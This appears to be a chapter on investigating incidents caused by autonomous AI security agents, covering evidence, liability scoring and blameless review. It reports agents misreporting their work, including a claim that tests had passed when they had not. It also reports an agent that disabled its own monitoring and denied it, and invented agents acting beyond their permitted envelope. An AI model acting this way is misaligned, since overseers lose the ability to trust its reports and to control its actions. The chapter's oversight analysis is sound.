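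These comparisons can also be used to check a company's claims about its agent. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim is checkable only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding whether the claim holds. Suppose a managed service provider tells customers that an analyst approved every server isolation in March. The EDR console shows 40 isolations. For 39 of them, the identity system holds an approval that names the server and predates the isolation. For the other, the only record of approval is a click logged by the agent's own chat window.

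If the identity system's log is complete, that one isolation disproves the claim. If a storage fault destroyed the log for that hour, the verdict should be "undecidable", and the loss of the log is a separate failure. Zhao points out that one authenticated exception can disprove the claim, but proving it takes an independent record that would have shown any exception. Even a complete set of approvals wouldn't show what the analysts understood when they gave them.

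### What an agent's explanation is worth

When asked why it isolated the server, the agent will usually give a sensible answer quickly, but it generates that answer as new text, which is not guaranteed to describe what produced the decision. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to record agents' reasons, acknowledges that an agent may make up a coherent story afterwards or give reasons that sound plausible but mean little.

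Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of their actions. Across 5,115 sessions, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report contained four claims. More troubling for an investigator, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files for text. How often reports were false is unknown, because the automatic check for false claims agreed poorly with manual checks.

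Agents' descriptions of their own habits are unreliable too. When *AgentHabit* (2026) surveyed 14 models on how they typically present their corrections, 96.4% of the answers described openly admitting the mistake. The models did so in 22.9% of observed cases. An agent's explanation can also be false. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that an agent removed a monitoring tool and then falsely denied it.

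The explanation is still worth keeping as a source of leads. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* compares it to a doctor's case notes, which are also self-reported, and suggests verifying that an agent that reports ruling something out ran the relevant checks. If the hospital's agent reports that it consulted the change calendar, the calendar's access log should show a search at 01:52.

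Rerunning the case is a better test of cause than reading the agent's stated reasons. The team can run the agent 20 times on the stored inputs and 20 times on the same inputs with the missing calendar entry added. If the agent isolates the server in 18 of the original runs but only one of the changed runs, the missing entry made the difference.

### Two invented incidents

Kang and colleagues offer a procedure for turning such evidence into findings about responsibility. The reviewer establishes how much authority the agent was using, whether the action was inside the operating envelope, what each organisation's role record shows, and whether the deployer took due care. The last step is to decide on repairs. They apply the procedure to the two earlier invented cases, an application server isolated during an approved migration and a mass lockout caused by a wrong clock.

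The migration case fails only on the envelope. The deployer bears most of the responsibility because it hadn't connected the agent to its change calendar. The supplier shares some because it hadn't tested how the agent handles changing data, and the infrastructure provider is responsible for delivering usable logs. The fixes include a maintenance check and a requirement for two independent signs of ransomware.

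The lockout also falls outside the envelope, and human oversight failed because the agent alerted people only after it had revoked credentials across the organisation. The reviewers find four omissions: no signal that maintenance was under way, no test with a wrong clock, late escalation, and no cap on how many accounts one action could affect. The agent can no longer revoke credentials organisation-wide, and any serious action on accounts now needs approval from both the SOC supervisor and the owner of the identity system.

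To judge due care, Kang and colleagues use seven conditions that they call a safe harbour:

1. The deployer has a current version of the envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and can review them within a time limit.
3. Independent testers have tried the agent inside its envelope, with simulated attacks and in audit mode.
4. The logs are tamper-evident.
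5. The deployer installs safety updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff have several ways to override the agent, and rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule.
7. The deployer reports incidents after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

In law, a safe harbour protects anyone who meets its conditions. This one gives no legal immunity and only organises the evidence.

### Putting a number on accountability

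The same paper combines the findings in a formula for how much the deployer has to answer for:

L = α × E + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × S

E is 1 if the action was outside the envelope and 0 otherwise. P_int is the intervention probability, the chance of a qualified override in time. S is 1 if the deployer materially failed a safe-harbour condition. The weights α, β and γ are left for each organisation to set. With illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and assumed override probabilities of 0.9 for the migration and 0.1 for the lockout, the scores are:

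| Case | Envelope | Override | Safe harbour | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Lockout, no condition failed | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Lockout, one condition failed | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.97 |

The paper counts no failed conditions in the lockout, but by its own account the agent revoked everyone's credentials before anyone could review the decision, which seems to breach the second condition. Counting that breach would make 0.97 the fairer score. Poor oversight would then count twice, once through P_int and once through S.

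The migration score is also doubtful. Kang and colleagues treat the agent's actions there as reversible and lower-impact, but the agent also froze the application's service account, which is high-impact by their own definitions. High-impact actions need advance authorisation and approval by two people, and neither appears in the scenario. If the deployer had neither, the second condition fails and the score rises from 0.53 to 0.73.

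The weights are arbitrary, and changing them can change which of two incidents looks worse. In a third case, an agent acts inside its envelope, but nobody could have stopped it and the logs weren't tamper-evident. With the original weights, this case scores 0.50, slightly less than the migration's 0.53. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it scores 0.70 and the migration scores 0.34.

More seriously, a deployer can lower its score by granting the agent more power. If the envelope had allowed the agent to isolate any server at any time, the migration case would have scored 0.03 for the same outage. The third safe-harbour condition might catch this, since testers would have had to try the agent across the wider envelope, but failing that condition adds only 0.2. The formula also ignores the size of the harm, and a low score for the deployer doesn't show that the vendor is responsible.

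Nobody has compared these scores with the findings of real investigations. For now, the three questions behind the formula are more useful than the total. A reviewer can ask whether the agent had permission, whether anyone could have stopped it, and which precautions were missing, then report the answers separately. The reviewer should also ask whether anyone should have given the agent that permission.

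### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, notes that we usually hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible, which assumes they can predict and control it. He argues that they can't do this, even in principle, when the machine changes its behaviour by learning, so holding them responsible would be unjust. Society then has to either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

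Responsibility can also be hard to allocate when every part of a system is predictable. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands in computing, where so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible for its failure. At the hospital, the migration team, the engineer who let the agent isolate servers, and the agent's vendor can each truthfully say that the outage wouldn't have happened without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that allocating responsibility gets harder as systems become more complex.

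In practice, people usually find somebody to blame, often the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, an operator who had little control over the system absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. In a SOC, the operator would be the night analyst who had four minutes to approve an isolation and a prompt that didn't mention the migration. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing harm in multi-agent systems, builds on an older result that tamper-evident logs let a party that behaved correctly defend itself against a false accusation, and the analyst's best defence is a stored copy of what the prompt showed.

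Security Boulevard's *AI-Powered Security Operations* claims that an automatic lockout shifts liability from the human operator to the algorithm. But an algorithm can't be held accountable, so this would leave the locked-out user with nobody to turn to. The article is more convincing when it distinguishes recording what happened from identifying who decided to let the software act.

That distinction supports the main reply to Matthias, that deployers remain answerable for the authority they chose to grant. The hospital could estimate from tests how often its agent would be wrong, and it decided which machines those mistakes could affect. It also chose the cap, the timer and the people on call. It can be responsible for those choices even though it couldn't predict that the agent would isolate this server on this night.

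A harder test of this reply is an error that no reasonable validation would have found. Ordinary checks would have exposed the faults in both invented incidents, because migrations and wrong clocks are routine and a team could have simulated either in an afternoon. Suppose a company lets an agent isolate its payment server after 300 correct isolations in separate incidents and 20 exercises. A new version of a compression program starts writing files that look encrypted, and in the same minute a power fault interrupts the backups. Two independent signals point to ransomware, every check passes, and the agent isolates a healthy server. If such a coincidence affects one isolation in 100,000, a test with 300 isolations had a 0.3% chance of including it.

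It would be unfair to blame anyone for failing to foresee this. The head of payments still has to explain why the agent had power over the server, get the server running again, and make sure customers who lost money get whatever the company owes them. If the company had no timer on the isolation, the head of payments has to explain that too, because a timer limits the damage from errors that nobody can foresee. The reply therefore shows that somebody must answer for the harm, but not that anybody deserves blame. Matthias is right that sometimes nobody does. This also happens with ordinary machines, though probably less often, because engineers can list more of the ways they can fail.

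The reply is weaker if the deployer didn't really choose. A vendor that switches on automatic isolation by default, or replaces the model without notice, has made part of the decision and should answer for that part, whoever is legally liable. A small customer may also have no practical way to test what it buys. But a deployer can't plead ignorance if it could have asked for test results and didn't.

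### Finding causes without blame

People who expect punishment have good reason to leave things out when they describe what happened. Many software teams therefore hold blameless reviews, in which they assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew and ask why the mistake made sense at the time. This can go wrong if people take "no blame" to mean that nobody has to do anything afterwards. Teams can avoid that by assigning each repair to a named person with the power to carry it out, even if somebody else made the mistake.

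The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a method called Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) for security incidents involving agents. Instead of looking for one broken part, investigators draw up the people and software that were supposed to keep the system safe, and ask what each one knew and why its controls didn't work. At the hospital, this might produce:

| What happened | Why it made sense | New duty |
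|---|---|---|
| The migration team made no calendar entry | Entries were optional for overnight work | Head of infrastructure: block migrations that have no entry |
| The agent took an empty calendar as proof that no work was planned | Every test had used a complete calendar | Head of detection: add cases with missing entries to the tests |
| The envelope included the records server | An engineer had added all servers at once to save time | Head of security operations: remove every server the wards depend on |
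| The on-call engineer couldn't release the server | Only day staff had permission | SOC manager: give night staff permission and rehearse monthly |

Each duty also needs a deadline and a test that shows it is done. De La Cruz and colleagues distinguish failures in the AI's planning, in the controls around it, and in how it fits with people's work. The hospital had all three kinds of failure, so replacing the agent's model would have fixed at most one.

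A blameless review needs one exception. Anyone who knowingly edits the log, hides evidence or bypasses a control should face a separate disciplinary process. The two processes need different investigators, or staff will treat questions in the review as accusations.

### Findings that should reduce authority

One wrong action doesn't prove that an agent has become worse. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 independent actions, and an 8% chance of making three or more. If a laptop isolation was wrong but the damage was what the owner had accepted, the agent can keep its authority. Other findings justify a reduction after a single incident:

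| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent acted outside its envelope | Halt every automatic action that relies on the same control |
| The records can't show why the agent acted | Require approval for that kind of action until the records are complete |
| Nobody could have stopped the agent in time | Require approval on those shifts, if an approver is available |
| The agent's report contradicts an independent log | Stop relying on its reports to close cases; halt it if it may have concealed an action |
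| The damage was far greater than the owner had estimated | Require approval until the owner has recalculated the threshold |

An action outside the envelope should get the same response even if it stopped a real attack, because the limit didn't hold and the agent may be wrong next time. The agent's authority may also have to shrink when the mistake was entirely human. The hospital's agent depends on the change calendar, so it shouldn't isolate servers on its own until the calendar is reliable, however well it judges everything else.

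A SOC can learn this before an outage occurs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prioritising reviews of cases in which a safeguard blocked an agent or a person refused an agent's request. If an analyst had refused the agent's request to isolate the records server because a colleague happened to mention the migration, the wards would have kept access to their records that night. But the calendar would still have been incomplete, and the next analyst might not have heard about the migration.
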